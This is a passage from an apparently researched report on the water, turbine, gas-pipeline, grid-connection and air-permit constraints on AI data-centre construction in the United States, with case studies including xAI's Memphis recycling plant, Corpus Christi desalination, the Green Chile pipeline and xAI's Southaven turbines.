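The team modelled three kinds of water: brackish groundwater with about 5,000 parts per million of salt, seawater with 35,000, and "produced water", which is brought up during oil and gas extraction and carries more than 50,000. The aim was to reduce the salt to below 500 parts per million. Reverse osmosis was the cheaper method but could not treat water much saltier than seawater. For saltier water, the team modelled mechanical vapour compression, which boils the water, compresses the steam so that it condenses at a higher temperature, and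 uses the heat released to boil more water. They also tested combinations of the two methods.

A combined system designed to minimise brine recovered 736 litres of fresh water from every 1,000 kilograms of seawater, at a cost of $3.20 per cubic metre. Treating produced water gave a similar yield but used four times as much energy and cost three times as much. Designs that left little or no liquid brine recovered 4% to 220% more water than designs with conventional disposal, and used at least 12% more energy. Even the option that used the most energy needed only a small part of a data centre's total power, which agrees with the calculation above.

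The paper also compares three sites using a new index of how much a data centre's choice of desalination adds to local water stress. The index accounts for the cooling method, the local salty water, the scarcity of fresh water and the method of brine disposal. A hypothetical project in Longview, East Texas, scored best, as Anthropocene Magazine also reports. It would treat brackish groundwater by two-stage reverse osmosis, with high water recovery, low cost and moderate energy use. Across the scenarios, the effect on water stress grew between 2023 and 2030, slightly in some and substantially in others. Designs that recovered more water lowered the index by 40% where water was very scarce.

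At $3.20 per cubic metre, water for the 1 GW campus would cost about $50 million a year, roughly 0.5 per cent of the $10–12 billion that Cleanview estimates a gigawatt of computing brings in. Even tripling the price would make little difference to the owner, but such prices would matter to a city. In Corpus Christi, large industrial users pay about $4.50 per 1,000 gallons ($1.19 per cubic metre), and households already complain about their bills.

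Produced water looks attractive because there is so much of it. Vaibhav Bahadur, one of the researchers, says that the Permian Basin, the oilfield in West Texas, produces enough each day to fill 1,200 Olympic swimming pools. (Anthropocene Magazine's figure of 8 billion gallons is ten times what the pools would hold.) At the study's yield, 1,200 pools a day could cool about fifty 1 GW campuses. Oil companies now truck or pipe most of the water away and inject it underground, which can cause earthquakes, and Bahadur expects them to run short of room for it by about 2030. *Gaining momentum* (Allen, 2026) still lists cost, treatment and regulation as the main hurdles to reuse.

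### The Memphis recycling plant

Memphis takes all its drinking water from the Memphis Sand Aquifer. A thick layer of clay shields the aquifer from polluted groundwater above, but scientists have found six breaches in the clay and suspect 36 more. Pumping near a breach can pull pollution through it. The city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, was planning a water recycling plant long before xAI arrived but lacked the money to build it. When xAI chose Memphis for Colossus 1, local officials asked the company to build the plant, and it agreed. *XAI sidelines major water reuse project as IPO looms* (Wittenberg and Willson, 2026) covers this history in detail.

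The recycling plant would take treated sewage from the nearby municipal works and clean up to 13 million gallons a day for industrial cooling. That is about three and a half times the 3.7 million gallons a day xAI has requested for its first two data centres, so factories and a nearby gas power plant could use the water too. The data centre would open before the recycling plant, which was due to open in autumn 2026, and xAI would buy drinking water from the utility until then.

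The project moved quickly for six months. xAI broke ground in October 2025 and received Clean Water Act permits in January 2026 and further construction permits in early March. That month Gwynne Shotwell, an executive at its parent company SpaceX, praised the plant at a White House meeting with President Trump. Work stopped in April, with custom-built equipment stored in a warehouse and tens of millions of dollars already spent. xAI's project manager told a local newspaper that the pause had surprised him.

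Musk said that xAI needed to finish Colossus 2 and make it stable before building the water plant. The head of the utility hinted that cost was a reason, since xAI had expected to spend $80 million and the utility had told it at the first meeting to expect about $200 million. Critics also pointed out that SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public and might have wanted to cut spending. All three explanations could be partly true. But even $200 million is small compared with the cost of a gigawatt data centre, and a company that badly wanted the plant could have paid for it. It seems most likely that the plant was a lower priority for xAI, because Colossus 2 would earn money while the plant would mostly earn goodwill, and xAI could still use drinking water in the meantime.

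xAI had no obligation to finish the plant, and the city could not order it to do so because the plant was a private development with no public subsidy. A land deal allowed the city to buy the site back if xAI made no substantial progress, but only if construction had not begun.

In June 2026 the company promised the mayor that it would resume work by the first quarter of 2027. Johnson (2026), in *Public Urges Written Confirmation on Wastewater Treatment Facility*, reported that residents wanted the promise in writing. Wastewater Digest's *xAI commits to restarting Memphis wastewater recycling project in 2027* reports that the original engineering team had left by then, and that the utility said xAI would need a new design team before building could restart. The company sent a letter in September. The Daily Memphian's *After delays, officials confirm construction of SpaceXSI’s wastewater-treatment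 plant will resume* reports that city officials confirmed on 20 November that construction would resume in January.

AI engineers could have shortened part of this delay, since they would not leave for other jobs and could redo drawings quickly. They might also have spared managers from choosing between two projects, although the same pipefitters still could not have worked on both sites at once. The simplest remedy would have been a contract that made xAI pay for finishing late, but the city had none.

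### Corpus Christi's Inner Harbor plant

In Corpus Christi, the city wanted to build a desalination plant that industry was supposed to pay for. The area's refineries and chemical plants use more water than the region's 500,000 residents combined. One plastics factory, owned jointly by ExxonMobil and the Saudi company SABIC, used 13.5 million gallons a day in 2025, a little more than the hypothetical 1 GW campus. In 2014, a dozen of the largest users began planning their own desalination plant. They had given up by 2016 because they would have needed their own pipe network and would still have wanted the city's as a backup, according to Texas Public Radio's *How a bid to beat drought drove Corpus Christi to the brink*. The city could use its existing pipes and borrow cheaply from the state.

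In 2018 the companies offered to pay an extra 31 cents per 1,000 gallons towards a public plant in return for an exemption from drought surcharges. The council accepted unanimously. The city obtained its state permits for a plant on the Inner Harbor with a capacity of 30 million gallons a day.

The companies had agreed to a fixed fee, however, while the plant's estimated cost rose from $758 million to $1.2 billion. By 2025 the fee was worth about $6 million a year, and expected payments on the plant had reached nearly $70 million a year. At full output, those payments would come to about $6.40 per 1,000 gallons, more than industrial customers were paying in total for their water. Residents would have had to cover the gap. The council cancelled the project in September 2025, after spending at least $50 million on it.

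After five years of drought, the reservoirs fell below 8% of capacity in May 2026, and the industrial companies rushed to drill emergency wells. Heavy rain in July ended the immediate danger. In early September the council voted again on the desalination plant, estimated to cost about $979 million, and rejected it five to three. According to KRIS 6 News' *Corpus Christi at-large City Council races draw 15 candidates* (2026), supporters wanted a drought-proof supply and pointed to the available state loans. Opponents objected to the cost for ratepayers, to the site, and to the discharge of brine into an enclosed bay, where it might create zones with too little oxygen for marine life. Many of them said they would support desalination somewhere else.

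This plant failed to win consent, largely because of money. Engineering and permits did not stop it. An outside buyer offering to pay the whole bill would have resolved the complaint about water rates, though not the one about the bay, and might well have won over the one or two members needed. The price is also somewhat suspect. Inner Harbor would cost about $33 million for each million gallons of daily capacity, compared with $6 million for the Memphis recycling plant on xAI's estimate and $15 million on the utility's. Seawater is harder to treat than sewage, but the gap still gives cities with spare sewage good reason to recycle it first.

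On 3 November 2026, voters approved by two to one a city charter amendment that ends the 2018 deal, according to Texas Public Radio's *Corpus Christi approves water charges for industrial giants* (2026). Large users will pay an extra $3 per 1,000 gallons when the reservoirs drop below 30%, $6 below 20%, and $12 in a declared emergency. At the $6 rate, the plastics factory would owe about $81,000 a day. (Texas Public Radio gives $810,000, which does not match the rates it reports.) The change takes effect only after five years, and the city manager expects industry to challenge it in court. The amendment would also abolish the 31-cent fee, so the plant would lose the only contribution industry had promised.

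The same election has not yet settled whether the city will build the plant. All nine council seats were on the ballot, and only Mark Scott, who supports the plant, won outright. The other eight seats go to runoffs on 12 December, according to KRIS 6 News' *Corpus Christi at-large council race heads to three-way runoff for two seats*. KEDT's *2026 Corpus Christi Mayor Runoff* (2026) reprints a written answer in which the mayor, who is in one of the runoffs, promises to bring Inner Harbor straight back to the council. David Peña, the leading candidate in District 5, has also promised KRIS 6 News that the plant will go ahead. But three candidates are competing for the last two at-large seats, and a KRIS 6 News survey listed two of them as opponents, so at least one opponent will win. Even if a supporter wins the other at-large seat, supporters will need three of the remaining six seats to reach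 five votes.

### Private plants in Texas

CC Polymers, a plastics company with owners from Taiwan, Indonesia and Mexico, may finish the first seawater desalination plant in Texas while Corpus Christi is still arguing over desalination. The company plans to start up the plant, with a capacity of 9 million gallons a day, at its factory near the city early in 2027. Inside Climate News' *How Texas Could End Up Paying an Israeli Company Billions for Water* reports that the city intends to buy some of the water. The plant is less than a third the size of Inner Harbor and would supply slightly less water than the 1 GW campus needs for cooling. But its owners needed water for their own factory and did not have to ask residents to finance the plant, so they avoided the argument that defeated the city's project.

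IDE Technologies, an Israeli firm that has built more than 400 desalination plants, plans to build one on Harbor Island, on Corpus Christi Bay, that would eventually produce 100 million gallons of water a day. The project would cost about $6.4 billion, including nearly seven miles of undersea tunnels and more than 200 miles of pipelines to inland cities. IDE would finance the plant, and a state water agency would develop the pipelines. Texas approved the plant's final permit on 23 September 2026.

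IDE still needs customers. It plans to announce a price in January 2027, and Corpus Christi will then decide whether to sign a contract that requires the city to pay for the water even if it doesn't use it. IDE says it would cover any cost overruns, which residents feared they would have to pay for at Inner Harbor. But private borrowing costs nearly twice as much as public borrowing, and customers would ultimately pay for that. Council member Gil Hernandez, who opposed Inner Harbor, thinks cheaper construction could make up the difference, since by his account the city pays two to three times what a private builder does. Several earlier proposals for private plants in Texas failed because rivers and aquifers were cheaper. At Freeport, the chemical company Dow considered an IDE plant but enlarged its reservoir instead.

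An AI company would be a good customer for such a plant because it could sign a contract lasting decades, and a water price that ratepayers would fiercely oppose would barely affect its costs. Some data-centre owners are already buying their own treatment systems. Water Technology's *Gradiant to deliver hyperscaler water package in West Texas* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the water-technology firm Gradiant announced a contract to supply a large campus with a complete water and wastewater system that discharges nothing into rivers or lakes. Such an arrangement doesn't require a city to borrow money or a council to approve a rate increase. The owner still needs the right to take water, and the largest unused source in that dry region is oilfield wastewater, which costs three times as much to clean as seawater.

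## Equipment, gas pipelines and grid connections

An AI company can usually solve a water shortage by spending money. Turbines, fuel and grid connections are harder to buy because the company depends on manufacturers, pipeline owners, utilities and regulators that have other customers and duties.

### Turbines, transformers and switchgear

A company that orders a heavy gas turbine now will probably wait five to seven years, according to BIC Magazine. Holbrook and colleagues put the first free delivery slots after 2030. Some buyers may get one sooner, since the law firm Foley & Lardner reports that one large maker, Mitsubishi Power, is sold out only through 2028.

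A power plant also needs transformers, which change the voltage, and switchgear, the breakers and switches that direct power and cut off faults. A data centre needs both too, so it and its power plant compete for the same equipment.

| Equipment | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy gas turbine | 5–7 years | BIC Magazine |
| Step-up transformer, which raises a generator's voltage to that of the grid | Up to 144 weeks (2.8 years) | BIC Magazine |
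| Other large power transformers | Up to 128 weeks (2.5 years) | BIC Magazine |
| Bushings for tap changers, a small transformer part | 3–5 years | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Switchgear and most other critical electrical items | Over a year | Knuhtsen and colleagues |

The last two rows come from another SemiAnalysis article, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). A transformer maker that has no bushings in stock can't meet the shorter times in the table. BIC Magazine says transformer lead times have "ballooned" from 24–30 months before 2020, but 128 weeks is about 29 months, so at least one figure must be wrong.

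The backlog of turbine orders is still growing. Foley & Lardner puts global orders at 110 GW and manufacturing capacity at 60 to 70 GW. These are apparently yearly figures, because GE Vernova alone ended 2025 with 83 GW on contract. If so, the backlog grows by 40 to 50 GW each year that orders continue at this pace.

Turbine makers can't expand quickly, partly because few foundries can make the blades for a turbine's hot section. These blades spin in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, so foundries cast them from nickel alloys with fine cooling channels inside, often growing each blade as a single crystal. The same foundries also supply jet engine makers. Aurora Tenorio of the research firm Wood Mackenzie blames delays in hot-section parts, a shortage of specialised workers and limited assembly capacity. Transformer makers face a similar constraint in the supply of special steel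 for transformer cores. The United States has one main producer of this steel and imports about 80% of what it needs.

New factories take two to three years to build. Hitachi Energy announced a transformer plant in Virginia in September 2025 and expects to start running it in 2028. Manufacturers also have reason to fear a glut, because the American rush to build gas plants around 2000 ended in a collapse of orders and a factory takes decades to earn back its cost. Some of today's demand is speculative. Holbrook and colleagues describe buyers who have paid deposits on turbines without having a site for them. With turbine prices up 195% since 2019, a cautious manufacturer can earn a good profit without expanding much.

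Some speculators have profited by reselling their turbine delivery slots. In the clearest public example, a buyer paid 16% more than the original price for a slot, or 46% more including all costs. Such buyers typically get a turbine within about two years instead of five. Wood Mackenzie expects new turbines to cost $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027. A 46% premium on that price would add $276 million per gigawatt, which is eight to ten days of the income that Cleanview estimates for a gigawatt of computing. An AI company would readily pay that, but resales don't increase the world's supply of turbines, so the shortage still limits how fast generating capacity can grow.

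Piston engines partly avoid this bottleneck, because they need no single-crystal blades and utilities seldom want them. Caterpillar is nearly tripling its output of large engines from the 2024 level. INNIO, which makes the Jenbacher engines ordered for OpenAI's Shackelford County campus, plans to go from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. It is growing from a small base, however. The 2.6 GW of engines that Texas has permitted for Shackelford would have taken up about three-quarters of INNIO's 2025 output.

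Engines still need transformers and switchgear, and Holbrook and colleagues think this equipment is increasingly the bottleneck for projects. Buyers reserve it early, paying deposits of 10% to 15% for on-site power systems. Some turn to Chinese manufacturers, and Knuhtsen and colleagues believe xAI is one of these buyers. AI could help by tracking every production slot offered for resale and redesigning a plant around whatever machine is available. Project Jupiter's developers allowed for a change of machine in an early permit application, which listed two makes of turbine "depending on availability for purchase", but the regulator still has to approve the one delivered.

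### Gas contracts and the right to lay a pipe

A plant with firm gas supply has a contractual right to a set quantity every day, delivered at a named point and sometimes at a minimum pressure. Interruptible supply is cheaper, but the pipeline company can cut it off when the pipeline is full, which tends to happen in cold weather, when demand is high. An off-grid data centre needs firm supply. It may also need a second pipeline, stored liquefied gas or engines that can burn another fuel, in case the main pipeline breaks.

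Most large campuses need a lateral, a branch line from an existing pipeline to the site. In Texas, a lateral that stays within the state needs approval from the Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator, and sometimes a federal permit to cross water. Developers there increasingly build their own laterals. Crusoe filed for the 16-inch line to its Abilene power plant, and the developer of a campus at Sweetwater has budgeted $120 million for 31 miles of pipe.

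The developer of a purely private gas lateral has no power of condemnation, the right to take land in exchange for compensation. The law reserves that power for projects that serve the public, and a pipe carrying one company's gas to its own plant generally doesn't qualify. If a landowner refuses to sell, the developer has to route the pipe around that property.

Interstate pipelines need a certificate from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) under section 7 of the Natural Gas Act, which also gives the holder the power to condemn land for the route. A company that already holds a "blanket" certificate can build routine additions after giving notice, provided no protest remains unresolved. FERC reviews larger or disputed projects individually. A pipeline within one state can still fall under FERC's jurisdiction if it is part of an interstate system.

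In Louisiana, a subsidiary of the pipeline company Energy Transfer is building the 13-mile Franklin Farms lateral. It will supply gas to the utility Entergy's new power plants, which will power Meta's Hyperion campus over the grid. The schedule allows 19 months from the federal filing in July 2026 to first gas in February 2028. Longer lines take more time, and the owner of a 111-mile pipeline across Mississippi that FERC approved in September 2026 expects first gas in April 2028 at the earliest, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *FERC Approves $1.1B Boardwalk Pipe to Flow M-U Gas to Southeast* (2026).

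### The Green Chile pipeline

Another Energy Transfer subsidiary, Transwestern, has had much more trouble with a lateral of similar length in New Mexico. The Green Chile pipeline would run 17.8 miles to Project Jupiter, the campus that Oracle is developing for OpenAI. It could deliver 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day (a dekatherm is the heat in roughly 1,000 cubic feet). That equals a steady 4.9 GW of heat, which could generate about 2.4 GW of electricity at 50% efficiency. The campus is due to have 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which would need nearly all of the pipeline's capacity.

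Transwestern's contract called for gas by 15 August 2026. Transwestern filed with FERC on 29 January, hoping to use its blanket certificate. On 13 April, FERC staff protested because the filing lacked a finding from the state's historic preservation office that the pipe would affect no historic sites. FERC's *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026) records that Transwestern did not supply the finding by the 13 May deadline, so the project moved to a case-specific review. A competent AI would have noticed on the first day that the finding was missing, but only the state office could have issued it.

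The route also crosses state trust land, and in March 2026 New Mexico's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused to let Transwestern use it. She refused again in July, citing minimal revenue and environmental harm, according to D'Ammassa (2026), in *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*. The Bureau of Land Management, however, approved the pipeline's route across 16 miles of federal land after a 14-day emergency review, according to its *BLM issues rights-of-way for Green Chile Natural Gas Pipeline*. Less than two miles of the route cross other land, but Transwestern has told FERC that it has no workable alternative route.

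This refusal may not be final, because the US Supreme Court held in *PennEast Pipeline v. New Jersey* (2021) that the holder of a FERC certificate can condemn even state-owned land. Much therefore depends on whether FERC issues the certificate. Its staff found that the pipeline would have no significant environmental effects, and 12 states have urged approval, according to WWNR Radio's *McCuskey Leads 12-State Coalition Supporting New Mexico Pipeline Project*. New Mexico's attorney general argues that the review should also have counted the data centre's emissions, because the pipeline has no other purpose (Source NM's *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review* (2026)). The 12 states reply that FERC has no authority over the data centre.

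In August, Transwestern moved its target to February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues calculated in September that meeting that date would require FERC to issue an order within two months, faster than for any comparable certificate on record. BIC Magazine's article on the commission's November approvals, *FERC approves Sabine Pass LNG expansion, four other natural gas projects*, does not list Green Chile, so February now looks unlikely. SemiAnalysis has changed its forecast considerably. In June it expected the campus to get its first power in 2029, but in September it expected first gas in April or May 2027.

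Even the spring date would be 15 months after the filing, less than the 19 months planned for Franklin Farms. Green Chile looks very late mainly because the contract allowed only six and a half months, which left no time for anyone to object.

*Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026) reported in October that Oracle was considering trucks as a substitute for the pipeline. A tanker of liquefied gas holds very roughly 900 dekatherms, so replacing the whole pipeline would take more than 400 loads a day. Trucks could start up part of the campus but not run all of it. Oracle has also asked for a link to the local grid, to help with late construction and commissioning and to provide emergency backup. County commissioners are due to vote on the link on 8 December, according to KRWG's *Oracle presents new Project Jupiter Community Benefits Agreement* (2026).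 Energy Transfer is planning a 500-mile pipeline from Texas to Phoenix. Source NM's *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027* (2026) reported that a branch of it, the Red Chile lateral, would run 50 feet from Green Chile.

A developer can avoid most of this by building where the gas is. The oilfields of West Texas produce more gas than their pipelines can carry. The price at Waha, the main trading hub there, was below zero on 118 of the first 131 trading days of 2026 (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). Drillers were paying customers to take the gas. Even there, other steps take years. The pipeline company Williams has just announced a 2.5 GW plant, probably in the same region. It expects to deliver the first power at the end of 2028 and finish the plant in 2030 (Bryce, *AI Goes To TX*).

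Pipeline approvals are mostly delays in this report's sense, because FERC can review many lines at once and approved five gas projects together in November. But a pipeline at full capacity is a rate limit on every plant that depends on it until someone builds another.

### How a grid queue works

Someone who wants to connect a power plant to the grid applies to the grid operator and joins a queue. The operator simulates the network with the new plant running and checks whether any line or transformer would overload. If so, the applicant has to pay for an upgrade, often splitting the cost with others who applied for the same area.

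Suppose a substation has room for 500 MW, and three solar farms of 400, 300 and 300 MW apply. Together they need a new line costing $100 million, which they split by size, so the largest owes $40 million and the others $30 million each. If the largest withdraws, the remaining 600 MW still doesn't fit, and the other two owe $50 million each. If one of them then leaves because of the higher cost, the last farm fits without the new line and owes nothing. On a real network, each withdrawal also changes the flows on distant lines, so the operator has to repeat the study before it can tell the remaining projects what they owe.

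Many power projects withdraw from the grid connection queue. According to Berkeley Lab data cited by Foley & Lardner, 76% of projects that had entered PJM's queue by 2020 never reached a connection agreement, compared with 60% in ERCOT. PJM operates the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, and ERCOT runs most of the Texas grid. Nationally, the median completed project takes more than five years from application to operation. BIC Magazine gives median queue times of 46 months in ERCOT and nearly 100 months in California. PJM fell so far behind that it stopped accepting applications for several years. It reopened in 2026 with a redesigned process, and Troutman Energy Report describes a separate fast track for a limited number of large plants.

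Data centres join a separate queue for large customers. Joining has been cheap, so developers have applied for sites they may never build on, sometimes requesting the same project in several places. ERCOT's large-customer queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW a year later and had reached 474 GW by November 2026. Record demand on that grid is a little over 90 GW. AI could make this worse by letting speculators prepare convincing applications for a few dollars each, and so file many more.

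### New rules for large customers

Texas has responded by making applications more expensive. Under Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, a large customer must prove it controls its site and pay at least $100,000 for the study and most of the cost of grid upgrades. It must also disclose duplicate requests and accept being cut off in an emergency. In August 2026 the governor in effect froze new data-centre connections while ERCOT audited the queue. Kern gives 10 December as the target date for the audit reports. The freeze did not cover off-grid plants, so Chevron could continue with its campus in West Texas.

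FERC has little authority over ERCOT's grid, which has few links to other states. Elsewhere, FERC regulates transmission, while the states have traditionally overseen how customers, including data centres, connect to the grid. In October 2025, the Energy Secretary told FERC to consider a national rule for connecting customers above 20 MW. In December, FERC ordered PJM to write clearer rules for data centres built beside power plants.

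Many lawyers expected a national rule to follow. Instead, on 18 June 2026, FERC ordered each of the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify its rules for large customers or change them. The operators serve nearly two-thirds of American electricity demand. The orders cover new customers of 50 MW or more, and Wilson and Li (2026), in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, set out what the commission wants:

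- studies that take 60 to 90 days, with deposits that rise as an application advances
- agreements that make the customer pay for upgrades even if it uses less power than planned
- a joint study for a data centre and the new power plant that will supply it
- service that the operator can interrupt, including temporary service while crews finish the upgrades

Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out that FERC's orders do not themselves change any operator's rules. Operators could ask for a pause until 16 November to prepare their own proposals, according to the National Law Review. When FERC issued the orders, PJM had no specific process for large customers, while the Southwest Power Pool, which covers the central plains, already had one and was furthest ahead. Wilson and Li expect little immediate effect but shorter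 queues in the long run. States will still decide who may sell electricity to a data centre, as Steptoe's *Accelerating Grid Access for Large Loads* notes.

Interruptible service could matter most to an AI company, because a grid is usually short of capacity for only a small part of the year. In an example from Holbrook and colleagues, a 1,000 MW data centre with 1,200 MW of its own generation might need a grid connection of only 250 MW, a quarter of the normal size. If its own plant failed completely, it would have to cut its computing by three-quarters or find 750 MW elsewhere. ERCOT already applies similar terms to data centres that take power from existing plants, and Texas had approved two such arrangements by May 2026. Both require the data centre to cut its use or switch to backup when ERCOT asks, so that the plant can return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes.

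Grid connection studies delay projects, but AI could speed them up a great deal because they are mostly simulation. The upgrades they call for would still limit how quickly projects connect. A 90-day study would often end with an order for a transformer that takes two and a half years to arrive, or with a new line that needs its own permits and crews. Faster studies would help most at sites that turn out to need no upgrade, and they would make withdrawals less harmful to the remaining applicants.

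### How much 2026 capacity is really late

Analysts disagree about how badly these shortages are holding back data centres. In April 2026, Bloomberg published figures from the research firm Sightline Climate, which had counted about 12 GW of American capacity due to open that year and only 5 GW under construction. Other outlets turned this into a claim that half the year's data centres faced delay or cancellation, for example *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open* (Wilkins, 2026). BIC Magazine cites a similar count from the consultancy MOCA Systems, with about 5 GW under construction out of 12 to 16 GW. The figures are so close that they may share a source.

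Knuhtsen and colleagues reject the conclusion. They say the count of capacity under construction is far too low, because their own satellite images show the two largest cloud companies alone building more than 5 GW. They also argue that most of the missing capacity was never likely to open in 2026. For example, Data City, a Texas project, promised 300 MW that year but showed no sign of work on the ground. Over six months, they changed their forecast for the end of 2026 by only about 1% for sites the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for leased sites.

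A stable forecast can still be inaccurate, and SemiAnalysis sells this one to investors. Some of the serious projects it cites also ran late. The developer of a New Jersey data centre for the cloud company Nebius promised 100 MW by the end of 2025 but had about 25 MW running in mid-December. The first 50 MW building took 10 or 11 months instead of the planned four, partly because suppliers delivered late.

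The two sides are mostly measuring different things. Since a data centre typically takes at least a year to build, a site with no construction under way in April 2026 was almost certain not to open that year. Sightline's count is therefore reasonable evidence that many announced dates were wrong, but poor evidence that companies had stopped or cancelled half of what they were building. Goldman Sachs takes a middle position, expecting 50% to 60% of planned capacity to open over the next two years (Martucci, 2026, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*).

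The most data-centre capacity the United States has connected to the grid in a year is 7.1 GW, so 12 GW also looks implausible from the start, even if on-site power added a few gigawatts.

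## Environmental permits

An environmental permit sets how much a plant may pollute the air or water, and on what conditions. The officials who issue it do not consider whether the plant is needed or whether its owner can afford it. In New Mexico, a developer may not start building or installing a source of air pollution until it has the permit, so even a rich company that could hire crews early has to wait. At Project Jupiter, Oracle could put up the data-centre buildings, which don't need this permit. But Gentin (2026) reported in *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* that work on the power plant had not begun by October 2026.

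### From application to appeal

Every large American gas plant needs an air permit. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the main standards, and state or local agencies usually issue the permits.

The developer estimates how much of each pollutant the plant would emit. It enters these figures into a dispersion model, which simulates how the wind spreads the exhaust and predicts what people nearby would breathe. The results go into the permit application. Project Jupiter's latest application was 648 pages long.

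The later stages vary by state. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Air Quality Permit Application No. 10732* (2026), a letter to one of Jupiter's developers, describes them for New Mexico. Once staff find the application complete, the department has 90 days to decide on a smaller source or 180 days for a major one. It publishes a notice and takes comments for 30 days. If anyone comments, it must make its own analysis available for another 30 days. If the head of the department finds significant public interest, there is also a hearing, where opponents can question witnesses. The department then denies the permit or grants it with conditions.

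The losing side can appeal a permit decision. In November 2025, the city of Hilliard, Ohio, appealed a permit for 73 MW of fuel cells at an Amazon data centre, according to Holbrook and colleagues.

The technical exchanges can go quickly. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Administrative Record Index* (2026) lists each document in Jupiter's second application by date. Staff sent their first questions on 12 May 2026 and received answers a week later. A second round took four days, and staff finished reviewing the air modelling by mid-June. Much of the rest of the index is public notices in English and Spanish and letters to neighbouring cities, federal agencies and dozens of tribes and land-grant communities.

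### How tonnage decides the kind of review

Regulators classify a plant by its potential to emit, which is the pollution it would release if it ran continuously for a year, subject to any legally enforceable limits. They count each pollutant separately, in US tons of 2,000 pounds. For gas plants, the important ones are usually nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, and carbon monoxide.

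| Potential to emit, per year | What it triggers |
|---|---|
| Below all the lines here | A minor-source construction permit from the state or county |
| 100 tons of any pollutant | A Title V operating permit, in addition to the construction permit |
| 100 tons, for combined-cycle plants and other listed industries | Major-source review |
| 250 tons, for simple-cycle gas turbines and other unlisted plants | Major-source review |
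| 100, 50, 25 or 10 tons of nitrogen oxides, where the air fails the federal ozone standard | A stricter major-source review |

In an ordinary major-source review, the developer has to install the best available pollution controls, model the effect on local air, and usually supply a year of air monitoring data. The public gets at least 30 days to comment. The Clean Air Act requires a decision within a year of a complete application, but Holbrook and colleagues say there are no national data on how long these reviews take.

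The stricter version applies where the air is already polluted. The plant has to meet the lowest achievable emission rate, and its owner has to pay for cuts of 1.1 to 1.5 tons at other sources in the area for each ton the plant adds. The threshold is 25 tons in Dallas and Houston, 50 in Chicago and Las Vegas, and 100 in Northern Virginia and Phoenix.

A Title V permit collects all of a plant's air-pollution obligations in one document and adds monitoring and fees, but no new emission limits. The owner applies for it within 12 months after the plant starts up, so it seldom delays the opening.

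Holbrook and colleagues give an example that shows how small a plant can cross these lines. Suppose a 250 MW plant with good pollution controls emits 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour:

250,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.10 g = 219 million g, or about 241 US tons a year

At the same rate, a 259 MW plant reaches 250 tons. In Houston, a 26 MW plant would reach the local limit. A combined-cycle plant would reach its 100-ton limit at about 104 MW, even though it burns less fuel for the same electricity.

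A developer can stay below the major-source threshold by accepting an enforceable limit on fuel, hours or emissions. Regulators call such a plant a "synthetic minor" source. A 500 MW plant at the rate above could emit 483 tons a year, but only 248 if its permit limits it to 4,500 operating hours a year. Inspectors must be able to check compliance with the limit, and if the owner later wants to relax it, the plant may face a full major-source review as if it were new.

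A data centre runs day and night, but an off-grid plant powering it never runs all its spare machines at once. Its owner can therefore often accept a limit on the machines' running hours that keeps emissions well below what the whole fleet could emit.

### Six days in Abilene

Cleanview reports that Crusoe's 360 MW plant at Abilene received approval in six days. The most likely explanation is a standard permit, whose conditions the state writes once for a whole class of equipment. The public comments while the state is writing those conditions, and afterwards staff mostly check that each plant meets them. Texas already had a standard permit for generators when Crusoe applied in 2024, and TCEQ, the state's environmental regulator, added a more flexible one for gas plants in January 2025.

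At 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour, a 360 MW plant running all year would emit about 348 tons of nitrogen oxides. Crusoe presumably promised cleaner exhaust or fewer operating hours to avoid a major-source review. Fewer hours would fit Oracle's description of the plant as a backup.

Another Texas case suggests that Abilene was not an exception. Holbrook and colleagues report that the state authorised a 560 MW fuel-cell plant 26 days after receiving the application, which carried a $900 fee. They warn that such a permit shows only that the equipment meets the state's conditions, and that the developer may still have no tenant, gas or money.

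### Southaven's temporary turbines

xAI ran its turbines first and got a permit later. Because it put Colossus 2's power plant across the state line, Mississippi's regulators handled the air permit. In July 2025 they wrote that they understood the turbines would be "mobile" and "temporary" because they would stay on flatbed trailers. Mississippi let such machines run for up to 12 months without an air permit.

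In March 2026 the state's Permit Board unanimously approved the permanent 41-turbine plant. But the new turbines were delayed, and while xAI waited for them, the state let it run some of the temporary ones for another five months, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

The civil rights organisation NAACP sued on 14 April 2026, arguing that the temporary turbines had needed permits from the start. In its complaint, it counted at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 MW and estimated that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That is nearly seven times the 250-ton threshold and implies a rate of about 0.36 grams per kilowatt-hour, well above the rate in the example. The NAACP now estimates more than 5,000 tons, apparently for the larger fleet xAI later installed. Both figures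 are the plaintiffs' estimates of what the turbines could emit, not measurements at the exhaust.

In June the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. It called such lawsuits "overly burdensome regulation" and said Mississippi had already decided that the turbines needed no permit, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October. On 30 October she also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss and held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air plan, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. She had not yet decided whether to order the turbines shut down while the case continues. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *Court Rejects Government’s Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026), considers the main legal questions ready for appeal.

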